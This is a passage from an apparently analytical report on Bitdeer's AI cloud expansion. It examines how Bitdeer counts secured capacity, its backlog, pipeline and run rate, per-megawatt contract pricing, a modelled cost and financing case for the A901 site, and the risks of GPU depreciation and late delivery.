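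A signed site without power, such as A901, counts. It is less clear whether a signed agreement counts before it takes effect. Tydal, where Bitdeer is the landlord, was in this position in June. Bitdeer (2026) announced on 29 June that it had signed the lease, but that the lease would take effect only if certain conditions were met, some of which depended on the tenant's own customers and suppliers. The company warned that the lease might never take effect.

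An agreement with Bitdeer as the tenant could have similar conditions, such as the owner obtaining a loan or a grid connection. Bitdeer's definition requires a signature, so the company could add capacity to the total on the day of signing and remove it months later if a condition wasn't met. It is unknown whether the agreements for A901 and A103 have such conditions.

A mine that Bitdeer owns but has not yet converted apparently counts as well. The 108.2 MW is hard to explain without Knoxville, where the AI facility will be complete in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Bitdeer can therefore count the same power connection both as online electrical capacity for mining and as secured AI cloud capacity. This isn't false, since the company controls the site. But at an owned mine, no landlord has promised to hand over a finished AI hall by a certain date, so Bitdeer has to design, finance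 and build the hall itself.

The definition also doesn't explain which of its own sites Bitdeer excludes. Bitdeer is considering AI uses for Rockdale and has earmarked land it owns at Weathersfield for colocation or AI cloud, but the total can't include either site at full capacity. Bitdeer must be applying another condition, perhaps a firm plan to use the site for AI cloud or a completion date before the target. Rockdale is "in active evaluation" and Weathersfield isn't due to receive power until the fourth quarter of 2028, so these conditions would exclude them. Without a published rule, outsiders can't tell when an owned site will be counted. Bitdeer could more than double its secured capacity by reclassifying all of Rockdale, without signing a new agreement.

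Secured capacity does not seem to include halls that Bitdeer owns but leases to another company. The main example is Tydal, where Volta, another cloud company, has leased 121 IT MW. The full lease can't be in the total, because 121 MW is more than the 108.2 MW available for Norway and the United States together. A literal reading of the definition would still include it, since Bitdeer owns the whole campus. Excluding leased halls makes sense, because Volta will sell the computing at Tydal and Bitdeer will collect rent.

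The distinction is harder to draw in Malaysia. Bitdeer counts all 9.5 MW of A102, although the facility can also serve hosting customers, who bring their own computers much as Volta will. It is unclear whether the 67 MW would stay in the total if Bitdeer used A901 entirely for hosting.

Bitdeer has not decided whether to use the third phase at Tydal for colocation or AI cloud. If it leases the halls to another company, it should subtract about 43 MW from its secured AI cloud capacity, even though it would still own the halls and have a paying tenant.

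## How much of the capacity has paying customers

Customers have committed to pay for roughly 25 to 30 MW of Bitdeer's 333.5 MW of secured AI cloud capacity, or about 8 percent. This is an estimate, because Bitdeer publishes the value of its contracts but not their total size in megawatts. Nearly all of the contracted capacity is at A102 and A201, two smaller Malaysian sites. Bitdeer had apparently not announced a customer for A901 by early December 2026.

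### Backlog, pipeline and run rate

Bitdeer describes demand for its AI cloud with three figures.

| Measure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | About $2.9 billion (end of September 2026) | Revenue expected from signed contracts but not yet earned |
| Pipeline | More than $10 billion (autumn 2026) | Possible value of deals still under discussion |
| Run rate | About $86 million a year (September 2026) | Revenue from current orders, expressed as a yearly amount |

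The first customer contract at A102 shows how the pipeline, backlog and run rate relate. Before the customer signed, the deal could only have been in the pipeline. When it signed in August, about $400 million went into the backlog. The run rate should rise by about $80 million when the service starts in the first quarter of 2027, and the backlog will then fall by about $80 million a year as Bitdeer earns the money.

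Adding the three figures would mix multi-year totals with a yearly amount and count some money twice. The backlog includes what remains of the contracts counted in the run rate, and a deal in one month's pipeline can be in the next month's backlog. The figures also can't be compared directly. Bitdeer expects to earn most of the $2.9 billion in about five years, from GPUs that are not yet in service, whereas earning $2.9 billion at $86 million a year would take 34 years.

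Of the three figures, the run rate is the closest to actual sales, which ran at about $82 million a year in the third quarter. The run rate has grown quickly. Bitdeer put it at $8 million in September 2025, and The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Reports $69M AI Cloud ARR and 783 Bitcoin Mined in April* shows that it rose 60 percent in one month in spring 2026. But neither the run rate nor the number of GPUs changed between August and September 2026.

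Utilization still rose from 92 to 95 percent that month, equivalent to about 130 more GPUs in use. EconoTimes noted that Bitdeer's definition of utilization also counts internal orders, so Bitdeer may have used the extra GPUs for its own work, which would raise utilization without adding revenue. Either way, selling the remaining 5 percent of the existing fleet at the current average price would add less than $5 million a year, so further growth depends on new GPUs.

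The backlog is firmer than the pipeline, but it is still a forecast. Bitdeer calculates it outside standard accounting rules, as the estimated revenue from signed commitments over their remaining terms. In its November results, the company cautioned that actual revenue depends on data centers receiving power, GPUs being installed and customers meeting their commitments, according to EconoTimes. Bitdeer first announced the backlog figure on 29 September and repeated it on 19 October, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer’s September Bitcoin Output Rises 200% From Year Earlier* (2026). The November results gave the same end-of-September figure rather than updating it.

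The pipeline has grown fastest, from more than $2 billion in August to more than $7 billion by mid-September. None of the potential customers in it have promised to buy anything, and Bitdeer does not publish how likely a deal must be before it includes it.

Some evidence suggests that the August pipeline was realistic. Bitdeer said then that the $2 billion represented about 24.5 MW. By the end of September, customers had signed for the other half of A102 and more than 70 percent of A201, about 20 MW worth at least $2.1 billion. The similar amounts suggest that many of these deals came from the August pipeline, though they may not have.

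Later deals may not close as readily, since the pipeline is now five times as large. Even if they all closed, they would not fill the secured capacity. At the prices customers agreed to pay at A102 and A201, $10 billion would buy 90 to 120 MW for five years, and Bitdeer has about 305 MW left to sell.

### The contracts at A102 and A201

Bitdeer sold A102's capacity in two parts. In August, one customer committed about $400 million to use about half of the 9.5 MW for five years. On 1 September, Bitdeer announced that the site was full, with five-year commitments worth more than $800 million in total. The second half therefore sold for about the same price as the first.

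The customers' names are not public. Bitdeer described the first customer as "of high credit quality," which is the company's own judgment and may not match a credit agency's rating. It did not repeat the phrase for the rest of the site. The second half could have gone to several customers, or the first customer could have taken more space, although Bitdeer describes A102 as a "multi-customer facility."

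Bitdeer may have won the first contract because of its speed. Retainna Lin, who runs its AI cloud business, said the company "entered a competitive process later than other providers and delivered ahead of them." The GPUs at A102 had no power yet, so "delivered" presumably refers to an offer with an acceptable start date, or perhaps to temporary capacity elsewhere. If speed did decide the contract, a late opening would be especially damaging.

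At A201, customers had committed to more than 70 percent of the planned 21.7 MW by 29 September. Bitdeer expects more than $1.7 billion from those agreements over five years. It is unclear how many customers there are, who they are, or whether any of them is also at A102. Two or three companies could account for most of the backlog. If one of them failed or withdrew, Bitdeer would have to find another buyer for several megawatts at the market price at the time.

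About 6.5 MW of A201 was still unsold at the end of September, or less if the true share was well above 70 percent.

### Do the contracts add up to $2.9 billion?

The two sites account for at least $2.5 billion of the backlog. That leaves up to $400 million, of which about $100 million is easy to explain.

At the end of August, the backlog was $900 million, and A102 made up a little over $800 million of it. The remaining $100 million or so was probably what customers still owed for GPUs already in use. At an annual run rate of $86 million, that is about 14 months of revenue, a plausible average for the time left on those contracts.

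The backlog grew by $2 billion in September, but the A201 contracts account for only about $1.7 billion of that. Rounding could explain some of the remaining $300 million, because "more than $1.7 billion" might mean $1.79 billion and both backlog totals are approximate. But even the most favorable rounding would leave about $100 million unexplained.

Bitdeer may have signed a smaller contract it didn't announce separately, perhaps for the second Johor facility. At A102 and A201 prices, $300 million over five years would pay for roughly 3 MW. Alternatively, existing customers may have extended their contracts, which would raise the backlog without raising the run rate or requiring new capacity. The published figures don't show which happened.

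The A901 agreement can't explain the difference, because Bitdeer signed it after the date of the backlog figure.

### Revenue per megawatt

Dividing each total by five years and by the capacity sold gives the yearly revenue per megawatt:

- A102: $800 million ÷ 5 years ÷ 9.5 MW = $16.8 million
- A201: $1.7 billion ÷ 5 years ÷ 15.2 MW = $22.4 million

The first figure is fairly reliable. The second depends on how much more than 70 percent of A201 is committed. If customers had taken 80 percent of the site, the revenue would be $19.6 million per megawatt. It would match A102's only if they had taken 93 percent, and Bitdeer would be unlikely to describe 93 percent as "more than 70%." A201's customers are therefore probably paying more per megawatt than A102's, by as much as a third.

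Both sites use the GB300 NVL72 and both sets of contracts run for five years, so neither the chips nor the contract length explains the difference. Bitdeer says value per megawatt also varies with the site and the "service mix." Some customers at A102 may be buying hosting, which earns less, or customers at A201 may be paying for more storage and technical support. Market prices may also have risen between August and late September.

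The price per GPU is easier to compare with other offers. If A102 has the same density as A201, it will hold about 56 systems, or 4,000 GPUs, and each GPU will bring in about $4.50 an hour, compared with about $6 at A201. Bitdeer's existing fleet, which includes much older chips, earns roughly $2.40 an hour for each GPU in use.

These are high prices for such long commitments. In November 2025, IREN, another Bitcoin miner, agreed to supply Microsoft with GB300 computing for five years for $9.7 billion. That contract covers about 200 MW of IT capacity, or $9.7 million per megawatt per year, less than half the estimate for A201. Microsoft signed most of a year earlier and presumably could negotiate a discount because it was buying far more capacity. Still, the gap is wide enough that A102 and A201 may not be a good guide to what a large customer would pay at A901.

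If Bitdeer filled A901 at those prices, the site would bring in $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. At the Microsoft price, it would bring in about $650 million.

### Why the Norwegian lease brings in less

Bitdeer's largest AI contract brings in far less per megawatt. Volta has leased the 121 IT MW at Tydal for 16 years, and Bitdeer expects about $4.7 billion in rent, or $2.4 million per megawatt per year. w.media's *Bitdeer signs US$ 4.7 billion lease agreement for AI data center* (2026) gives the average payment as $202 per kilowatt per month, which is the same rate.

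| Contract | Total value | Years | IT MW | Revenue per MW per year | Who buys the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A102 | Over $800 million | 5 | 9.5 | $16.8 million | Bitdeer |
| A201 | Over $1.7 billion | 5 | About 15.2 | $22.4 million | Bitdeer |
| Tydal | About $4.7 billion | 16 | 121 | $2.4 million | Volta's side |

A megawatt at A102 brings in seven times as much as one at Tydal, and a megawatt at A201 about nine times as much. Most of the difference comes from the price of the computers. A megawatt powers about six GB300 systems, each costing millions of dollars, and in Malaysia Bitdeer has to buy them and recover the cost before they become outdated. At Tydal it provides a building, cooling and a power connection, all of which last much longer than a GPU.

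Electricity accounts for a smaller part of the $14 million difference between A102 and Tydal. Volta reimburses Bitdeer separately for its power, while a cloud customer normally pays one price that includes it. A megawatt running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $0.9 million at an illustrative price of $100 per megawatt-hour.

So the higher revenue in Malaysia doesn't mean that those sites are seven or nine times as profitable. Bitdeer also has to pay rent at A201.

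The Tydal contract is more predictable too. It lasts more than three times as long, and Bitdeer does not have to guess what a five-year-old GPU will be worth. Letters of credit, which are promises by banks to pay if the tenant doesn't, are due to back Volta's obligations with about $1.3 billion, more than four years of average rent. Volta can also extend the lease by eight years, which would bring the total to about $8 billion. Rent during the extension would average $3.4 million per megawatt per year, 40 percent above the average for the first 16 years, which is consistent with rent rising by about 3 percent a year.

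As at A102, the company that will use the chips is unnamed. Bitdeer and Lowenstein Sandler, the law firm that represented Bitdeer in the deal, both call it "a leading AI lab."

The lease Bitdeer signed in June was conditional, but the conditions seem to have been met by August. In its second-quarter results, Bitdeer said the agreement had "earlier this month" turned part of its power capacity into contracted revenue. The AI cloud backlog doesn't include that revenue and is smaller than the Tydal lease. Together, the backlog and the lease would come to $7.6 billion of signed business, most of it rent.

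### The share that has customers

A102 and the committed part of A201 come to 24.7 MW. The 2 MW already operating at Cyberjaya is probably sold as well, given the high utilization of Bitdeer's GPUs. If the unexplained $300 million in the backlog is for new capacity, it adds 2.7 to 3.6 MW. The total is about 25 to 30 MW, or 7 to 9 percent of the 333.5 MW.

The share looks low partly because Bitdeer secured so much capacity in a short time. At the start of September it had 141.4 MW and had sold about 11.5 MW, also 8 percent. Over the next month or so, customers signed for at least 15 MW more, normally a good month's sales, but Bitdeer added 192.1 MW of capacity.

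Customers have committed to about 80 percent of the capacity that opens first, which is the 33.2 MW at A102, A201 and the first Cyberjaya block. A901, due by mid-2027, is twice the size of those three combined, and including it lowers the contracted share of the capacity due by then to 27 percent.

Tydal appears to be outside the secured total. If it is added to both the signed capacity and the total, Bitdeer has signed customers for about 150 MW out of 455 MW, or a third. This is a fairer measure of its whole AI business, but it is little evidence of whether Bitdeer can sell cloud services in Malaysia.

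### Has A901 found a customer since October?

The $2.9 billion backlog in Bitdeer's November results dates from before the agreement, so it cannot show how much of the new campus's capacity has paying customers. Insider Monkey's *Bitdeer (BTDR) Has a $2.9 Billion AI Cloud Backlog* still used that figure on 25 November.

Bitdeer probably has not signed a major customer for A901, since a large contract would be hard to miss. At A102's price, a customer taking a tenth of A901 for five years would add more than $560 million to the backlog, and Bitdeer issued a press release for a $400 million contract in August. It could still have a customer whose name and contract it has agreed not to disclose yet.

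Bitdeer announced the first A102 contract between four and seven months before the site was due to receive power, and the A201 commitments about three months before the building was due to be ready. On the same schedule, customers for A901 might appear between autumn 2026 and spring 2027, so it is too early to treat the lack of customers so far as a failure. But Bitdeer has nearly three times as much capacity to sell at A901 as it sold at A102 and A201 combined. If much of it is still unsold by the second quarter of 2027, Bitdeer will have to either leave halls empty or buy GPUs without a customer, which its stated policy rules out.

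### Could AI cloud revenue reach $7 billion in 2028?

Matthew Sigel, an investor known for managing a fund of crypto-related companies at the asset manager VanEck, has forecast that Bitdeer will earn about $7 billion from AI cloud in 2028. Such funds invest in Bitcoin miners, so he has a financial interest in other investors valuing miners as AI companies. That is a reason to check the assumptions behind his forecast.

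The A102 and A201 contracts together average $20.2 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, Bitdeer's full target of 350 MW would bring in $7.1 billion a year, which matches the forecast. The forecast therefore seems to require that all 350 MW are working, that customers pay for every megawatt throughout the year, and that new contracts pay as much per megawatt as the first ones.

The schedule alone makes the first condition difficult. Bitdeer aims to receive the last of the capacity by the end of March 2028, and at A201 it expects to need another three months to get the equipment working. If the capacity without a known delivery date arrived at an even pace between July 2027 and March 2028, and went into service three months after arriving, the average capacity in service during 2028 would be 308 MW, even with no delays, and revenue would be $6.2 billion. If all of that capacity arrived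 at the end of March 2028, revenue would be about $4.6 billion.

Full use is a bigger assumption. The existing fleet has 95 percent utilization, but it has only about 4,300 GPUs, and 350 MW would hold nearly 150,000 at the density planned for A201. The signed contracts at A102 and A201 are worth about $500 million a year, or 7 percent of the forecast. Bitdeer would have to sign customers for more than 300 MW in little over a year, and most of them would have to be much larger than any it has announced for its cloud.

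Prices could rise or fall. Contracts already signed should protect Bitdeer from lower prices for five years, but the rest of the capacity will sell at the market price at the time. Rental prices for the H100 fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025, as supply grew and newer chips came out. But A201 seems to have sold for more than A102 did a few weeks earlier. Some later sites will also have newer chips. If a megawatt of Vera Rubin systems does twice as much work as a megawatt of GB300s, customers may pay more per megawatt even as the price of each unit of computing falls.

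These cases are illustrations, not predictions:

| Case for 2028 | Average MW sold | Revenue per MW | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 350 MW sold all year, current average price | 350 | $20.2 million | $7.1 billion |
| Steady delivery to March 2028, all sold | 308 | $20.2 million | $6.2 billion |
| Same delivery, all sold at A102's price | 308 | $16.8 million | $5.2 billion |
| Same delivery, 80% sold at A102's price | 247 | $16.8 million | $4.2 billion |
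| Same delivery, half sold at the price Microsoft agreed in 2025 | 154 | $9.7 million | $1.5 billion |

Even the last case would be about 17 times the current run rate, so Bitdeer could fall well short of $7 billion and still have a much larger AI business than it does now.

Bitdeer's earlier projection suggests that this revenue could arrive late, though. The analyst's figure of more than $2 billion a year from 200 MW was also Bitdeer's "most optimistic scenario" for the end of 2026. The company has since sold capacity for roughly twice as much per megawatt as that scenario assumed, but very little of the 200 MW was in service by September.

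## Who pays for the GPUs, and who bears the risk

Filling A901 with GPUs would cost Bitdeer roughly $1.9 billion, about nine times the cash it held at the end of September 2026. Bitdeer wants customers to pay more than half of that in advance, and it plans to borrow against their contracts for much of the rest. It can't do either until customers sign, but it will probably owe rent even if none do, and that rent could exceed $160 million a year.

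### Prepayments, contract-backed loans and mining cash

In August, Bitdeer listed three sources of funding for its AI data centers: customer prepayments, operating cash flow, and "financing secured against contracted cash flows."

A prepayment is money a customer pays before receiving any computing. The provider usually credits it against later bills, so it works like an interest-free loan, although the customer may ask for a lower price in return. Bitdeer "seeks to structure" its contracts so that prepayments cover more than half of the "associated capital expenditure." The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer AI Secures $800 Million in Offtake Commitments for Malaysia Data Center* reports the same aim for A102 as a whole. Bitdeer has not announced how much any customer has paid.

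The timing of the prepayments is also unknown. Customers often pay one installment at signing and others as the equipment arrives. Bitdeer should eventually record the money as deferred revenue, meaning payments for services it has yet to provide. It had $115 million of deferred revenue across all its businesses at the end of June, down from $128 million six months earlier. The first A102 contract came in August, so any large AI prepayments would appear only in later accounts.

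For a contract-backed loan, the borrower usually sets up a subsidiary that owns the GPUs and holds the customer's contract. The lender releases money in stages as the equipment arrives. Once the service starts, the customer pays into an account the lender controls, and the parent company receives only what remains after running costs and loan payments. Most such loans end no later than the contract. The lender therefore depends on the customer's credit at least as much as on Bitdeer's, and it has nothing to lend against at a site without a customer.

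Operating cash flow is currently a weak source of funding. Bitdeer's operations used $158.5 million of cash in the second quarter of 2026. That figure makes the business look worse than it is, because it excludes $195.5 million from sales of the company's bitcoin, which Bitdeer counts as investing cash flow. Including those sales leaves $37 million for the quarter. At that rate, Bitdeer would need more than six years to pay for half of A901's equipment. The amount also rises and falls with the price of bitcoin.

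In August, Bitdeer described its building policy both as following contracted demand and as running ahead of it. The difference matters because if a customer signs before Bitdeer commits to a site, prepayments and loans can arrive in time for the first bills. At A901, Bitdeer seems to have committed to the building before a customer signed. Until one does, it has to pay any rent with money from mining, general borrowing or sales of new shares.

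### What Bitdeer can afford

Bitdeer's cash fell from $496.3 million at the end of June to $213.7 million at the end of September, according to *Bitdeer (NASDAQ: BTDR) revenue jumps 89%* (Griffin, 2026). Both figures include restricted cash, which the company can't spend freely.

Bitdeer had a net loss of $125.5 million on revenue of $320.7 million in the third quarter, which brought its loss for the first nine months of 2026 to $377 million. Much of that loss is depreciation on mining machines that Bitdeer has already paid for. EconoTimes reported third-quarter adjusted EBITDA, which excludes depreciation, interest, tax and some other items, of $69.6 million. But Bitdeer's interest costs had reached $32.5 million in the second quarter, and if they stayed near that level, they were equal to almost half of third-quarter adjusted EBITDA.

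At the end of June, Bitdeer owed $1.84 billion. About $517 million of that was due within a year, more than the cash it had by September. It owed $491 million of this short-term debt to a "related party," presumably Matrixport, a crypto finance company that Jihan Wu also co-founded. A crypto lender with ties to Bitdeer's founder may be more willing than a bank to extend its loans, but it is more likely to be short of money when the crypto market is weak, which is when Bitdeer would most need an extension.

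Borrowing from Matrixport is fairly expensive. The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Plans New $300M Convertible Bonds Aimed at Deleveraging* describes a loan facility of up to $400 million at 8.35 percent annual interest, which Bitdeer disclosed in September 2025.

Bitdeer has paid lower interest on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares at a set price. It sold $400 million of them at 4 percent in November 2025, along with $148.4 million of new shares, according to Cooley's *Bitdeer Announces $400 Million Convertible Senior Notes Offering* (2025). Early in 2026 it sold another $375 million at 5 percent. The conversion price for these notes is about 25 percent above a share price of $7.94, or roughly $9.93, according to Goodwin (2026), a law firm that worked on the sale. If investors converted all of these notes, Bitdeer would issue about 38 million shares, or 14 percent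 of the number outstanding in June. It bought financial contracts called capped calls to offset some of that dilution.

Not all the money from these sales was available for new projects. Bitdeer used part of the November money, for example, to buy back $200 million of older notes. It has also been selling shares on the open market, and its share count rose 15 percent in the first half of 2026. The share sales help fund the expansion, but existing shareholders now own a smaller part of the company.

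Bitdeer's AI cloud business made a gross loss of $2.3 million in the second quarter, with revenue of $14.0 million and direct costs of $16.3 million. Even excluding depreciation and share-based pay, its gross margin was only 12%. The margin should improve at the new sites if Bitdeer uses its own GPUs instead of buying computing capacity from other companies, but its results so far don't show this.

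### The cost of filling A901

Nvidia does not publish a price for the GB300 NVL72. Most industry estimates put the rack alone at $3 million to $4 million, and a working site also needs network switches, storage and cables. In 2025, IREN agreed to buy GPUs and related equipment, including these extras, from Dell for about $5.8 billion to serve its five-year Microsoft contract. The contract covers 200 MW, so the equipment costs about $29 million per megawatt.

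At that price, the equipment for A901's 67 MW would cost $1.94 billion, or about $4.9 million for each of the estimated 395 systems. Bitdeer could pay more because its order would be smaller and prices may have changed.

The model below assumes a full site and prepayments that cover half the equipment cost. None of the figures come from the A901 agreement.

| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
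| Rent | Same rate per megawatt as Bitdeer charges at Tydal | $162 million |
| Electricity | 84 MW all year at $100 per megawatt-hour | $74 million |
| Staff, repairs and software | 3 percent of the equipment price | $58 million |
| Depreciation | Equipment loses all its value evenly over five years | $388 million |
| Interest | 8.35 percent on $970 million, first year | $81 million |
| Total | | $763 million |

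The rent is the least certain figure because Tydal is a different kind of site in a different market. If A901's rent were half as much, the yearly total would fall by $81 million.

The electricity price is illustrative, but Bitdeer will probably pay far more in Malaysia than the $44 per megawatt-hour it averaged at its mines in the second quarter. The assumption of a full load all year is cautious.

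The interest rate is what Matrixport charged, and a loan backed by a strong customer might cost less. In June 2026, a subsidiary of Cipher Digital, another company with roots in Bitcoin mining, borrowed at 6 percent to build a data center in Texas, according to Davis Polk's *Stingray Compute $810 million notes offering*. A building lasts longer than chips, so 6 percent is probably near the bottom of the range for Bitdeer. That rate would save A901 about $23 million in the first year.

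A 20 percent increase in the equipment price would matter more, adding nearly $390 million to the initial bill and about $105 million to the yearly cost.

A full site would bring in $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion a year at A102 and A201 prices, giving a first-year profit of $365 million to $736 million before tax and head-office costs. Running costs (rent, electricity, staff and repairs) come to $294 million a year, so at A102's price the site would earn back the cost of its equipment in about 2.3 years.

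The project's modeled profit is very high and deserves some suspicion. In the model, the site keeps 74 percent of its revenue before depreciation and interest, while Bitdeer's AI cloud kept 12 percent on a similar measure in the second quarter. The model also assumes no idle hours, no refunds for outages and no delay between the first rent payment and the first customer payment. If Bitdeer paid full rent for three months while it installed the equipment, the rent alone would cost about $40 million.

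### Half full, or at lower prices

The next table varies the price and the share of the site that customers take. If the site is half full, the outcome depends heavily on whether Bitdeer has bought GPUs for the empty half.

| Case | Revenue | Costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, A201's price | $1,499 million | $763 million | +$736 million |
| Full, A102's price | $1,128 million | $763 million | +$365 million |
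| Full, 25% below A102's price | $846 million | $763 million | +$83 million |
| Full, price Microsoft agreed in 2025 | $650 million | $763 million | −$113 million |
| Half full, A102's price, half the GPUs bought | $564 million | $463 million | +$101 million |
| Half full, 25% below A102's price, half the GPUs bought | $423 million | $463 million | −$40 million |
| Half full, A102's price, all the GPUs bought | $564 million | $767 million | −$203 million |
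| Empty, no GPUs bought | $0 | $162 million | −$162 million |

A full site breaks even at about $11.4 million of revenue per megawatt per year, 32 percent below A102's price. If the site is only half full, the break-even rises to $13.8 million, because half as many customers have to cover the same rent.

Bitdeer's policy of buying GPUs only against signed contracts would save it about $300 million a year if the hall were half full. If it bought all the GPUs in advance, it would have to depreciate 14,000 idle chips and pay interest on them, with no prepayments to reduce the loan. Leaving the hall completely empty would cost less.

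IREN may still have made a good deal at Microsoft's price, despite the loss in the model, because it owns its site in Texas, pays no rent, and has cheaper electricity. Taking $162 million of rent out of the model would turn the loss into a profit of about $50 million, though IREN has to recover the cost of its own buildings. As a tenant, Bitdeer needs a higher price than a competitor with its own land and power. It has obtained one so far, but for much smaller blocks of capacity.

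Microsoft also agreed to prepay 20 percent of the IREN contract, or about $1.9 billion, which is only a third of the equipment cost. A customer large enough to fill A901 could insist on similar terms, and Bitdeer would then have to borrow about $1.3 billion instead of $970 million.

The loan would be easy to repay at recent prices. Repaying $970 million over five years at 8.35 percent would take about $246 million a year. At A102's price, the site would have $640 million a year available for that, even after crediting customers for their prepayments. At Microsoft's price, it would have only $162 million. A careful lender would presumably not finance half of the equipment at that price, so Bitdeer would need to put in more of its own money even though the site would earn less.

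Bitdeer would need much more money to fill all of the capacity it has secured. At IREN's price, equipment for the 331.5 MW that was not yet operating in July would cost about $9.6 billion, although some of that capacity will use other chips. If customers prepaid half, Bitdeer would still need $4.8 billion, which is more than its total assets of $3.4 billion in June. It can build at that scale only if lenders accept its customers' contracts as security.

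### Ten years of rent, five years of revenue

If A901's customers sign for five years, as those at A102 and A201 did, their payments will end about halfway through Bitdeer's ten-year agreement. At the assumed rate, Bitdeer would still owe about $810 million in rent.

It could then keep renting out the same GPUs. The loan would have ended and the equipment would be fully depreciated, so only the running costs would remain. At $294 million a year, these come to about $1.18 per GPU-hour if all 28,440 GPUs work all year. A102's contracts bring in about $4.50 on the same basis, so the price could fall by nearly three-quarters and still cover the running costs.

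Bitdeer should switch the GPUs off only if the price falls below $0.53 per GPU-hour, the running costs excluding rent. It would owe the rent with or without customers, so between $0.53 and $1.18 the site would lose money, but less than if it stood empty.

Bitdeer could instead install newer chips, if the building can supply enough power and coolant to each rack. It would have to raise another very large sum to do so in the early 2030s, with five years or less of the agreement remaining. Customers and lenders might want assurance that Bitdeer could stay in the building longer. The publicly known terms don't include a right to renew or leave early.

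US accounting rules generally require a tenant to record a lease as a liability when it gains use of the property, not when it signs. If A901 counts as a lease, the rent commitment would therefore appear on Bitdeer's balance sheet once the space is ready. Ten years of rent at the assumed rate, discounted at 8 percent, would add about $1.1 billion in liabilities. At the end of June, Bitdeer had $111 million of operating lease liabilities and roughly $1.1 billion of shareholders' equity.

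### How long do AI chips stay useful?

Depreciation is the largest cost in the model, and it depends on how long the hardware is expected to stay useful. Spreading the $1.94 billion over six years instead of five would raise A901's yearly profit at A102's price from $365 million to about $430 million, while spreading it over three would cut that profit to about $106 million. The company spends the same cash in each case, so the choice affects reported profit much more than it affects the money available to repay a loan.

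Companies in the industry disagree about how long servers stay useful. CoreWeave, the largest specialist AI cloud provider, estimates six years, while its competitor Nebius estimates four. In early 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development. At about the same time, Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years.

The argument that GPUs have a short useful life starts with Nvidia's release schedule. If each generation does far more work per megawatt, customers need fewer new chips for the same result, and the price of older ones has to fall. This matters especially in a building with a fixed power supply, where old racks use power that better ones could use. The investor Michael Burry made a version of this argument in November 2025, citing a product cycle of two to three years and accusing large technology companies of understating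 depreciation. The fall in H100 rental prices up to that point supported his argument.

The evidence from 2026 suggests the opposite. Early in the year, Bitdeer was preparing to raise its hourly price for the H100 because of strong demand, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Reaches 68 EH/s Hashrate and Completes $375M Note Offering*. Only 64 percent of its GPUs were in use then, so the planned increase was partly a bet on future demand. That bet looks reasonable in hindsight, since utilization reached 95 percent by September. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, similarly said in late 2025 that a group of H100s coming off contract had found a new customer at about 95 percent of the original price.

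Older chips can stay useful because not every job needs the newest ones. A company can train a large model on new GPUs and move older ones to smaller models or less urgent work. While chips are scarce, there is demand even for inefficient ones. But both examples come from companies that benefit when people believe chips last a long time, and both date from periods of strong demand. They show that a four-year-old chip can keep its price in a shortage, but they aren't enough to predict what a GB300 will be worth in 2032, after several more years of construction across the industry.

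For A901, the dispute matters less in the first five years than it appears to from the accounting. A customer with a fixed five-year contract has to keep paying even if better chips appear after two years, so the customer bears most of the risk of obsolescence. Bitdeer takes that risk back when the contract ends, or earlier if the customer can't pay.

### How CoreWeave pays for its chips

CoreWeave, which also began as a cryptocurrency miner, did much to establish the funding method that Bitdeer now plans to use. It borrowed $2.3 billion against its GPUs in 2023 and has since raised many billions more through subsidiaries that hold both chips and customer contracts.

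When CoreWeave prepared to list its shares in 2025, it told investors that customers typically prepaid 15 to 25 percent of a contract's total value. In the A901 model, prepayments of $970 million would be 17 percent of a five-year contract at A102's price. Because that contract would be worth nearly three times the price of the equipment, a deposit in CoreWeave's typical range could cover more than half of the equipment cost, which is Bitdeer's goal.

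CoreWeave has also kept losing money despite full order books. In the third quarter of 2025 it had revenue of $1.36 billion and an operating profit of $52 million, but interest cost it $311 million and it made a net loss of $110 million. It was borrowing for sites and chips that were not yet earning anything, as Bitdeer will have to do at A901. Even the operating profit depended on the six-year life, because a five-year life would have increased that quarter's depreciation of more than $500 million by about a fifth, enough to produce an operating loss.

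CoreWeave had an important advantage over Bitdeer in its signed contracts. They were worth $55.6 billion at that point, 19 times Bitdeer's backlog a year later, and its customers included Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, whose credit lenders could assess for themselves. Bitdeer hasn't publicly named its cloud customers. It can identify them to lenders privately, but outside investors can't tell whether those customers' contracts would support a cheap loan.

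### If a customer stops paying

In the model, if one customer took all of A901 at A102's price and stopped paying after two years, it would have about $580 million of unused prepayment left. The contract would probably let Bitdeer keep at least part of that, so a large prepayment also discourages the customer from leaving.

Bitdeer would still owe about $630 million on the loan. If it could rent the GPUs to someone else for more than about $2.20 an hour, roughly half of A102's price, it could cover the running costs and loan payments. Otherwise, the lender could take the chips, and would recover its money if they sold for about a third of their original cost. The lender is therefore fairly well protected, unless other buyers are in the same trouble at the same time.

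Bitdeer's shareholders have much less protection. If a subsidiary holds the loan and the lender has no claim on the rest of the company, losing the chips would end the debt. But Bitdeer would still have to pay for the building, with nothing left there to rent out.

A customer that pays in advance also takes a risk. If Bitdeer failed before delivering the service, the customer might have to wait with other creditors to recover its money, behind the lender with a claim on the GPUs. Large customers may ask for a guarantee or hold back part of the prepayment until the racks arrive. Either would make the prepayment less useful for buying the racks.

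The building's owner relies on Bitdeer being able to pay rent for ten years. The letters of credit behind Volta's lease at Tydal are worth about 28 percent of the total rent. The same share at A901 would be about $450 million, twice Bitdeer's cash in September. The owner has probably accepted less, perhaps a deposit and a guarantee from the parent company. If so, the owner bears part of the risk that Bitdeer never finds enough customers for the site, although it could offer the finished hall to another tenant.

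## What must happen for the site to open on time

Bitdeer will probably receive at least part of A901 by the end of June 2027, but it is unlikely to have the whole site working for customers by then. The company's published dates cover only the handover of the space, which requires the owner to finish the building and bring in electricity and any water the cooling needs. Before Bitdeer can sell cloud services there, it must also obtain chips it can legally use in Malaysia, then install and test about 395 racks of them. The chips seem the most likely cause of delay, because Bitdeer's policy is to buy them only after a customer has signed.

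All of these conditions have to hold, so the overall odds are worse than the odds for any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the building, the utilities, the chips and the installation each had an 85 percent chance of being on time. If the risks were unrelated, the chance of all four being on time would be about 52 percent. In practice, a single problem can cause several of the delays at once, so the combined chance would be somewhat higher at the same individual odds.

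### Finishing the building

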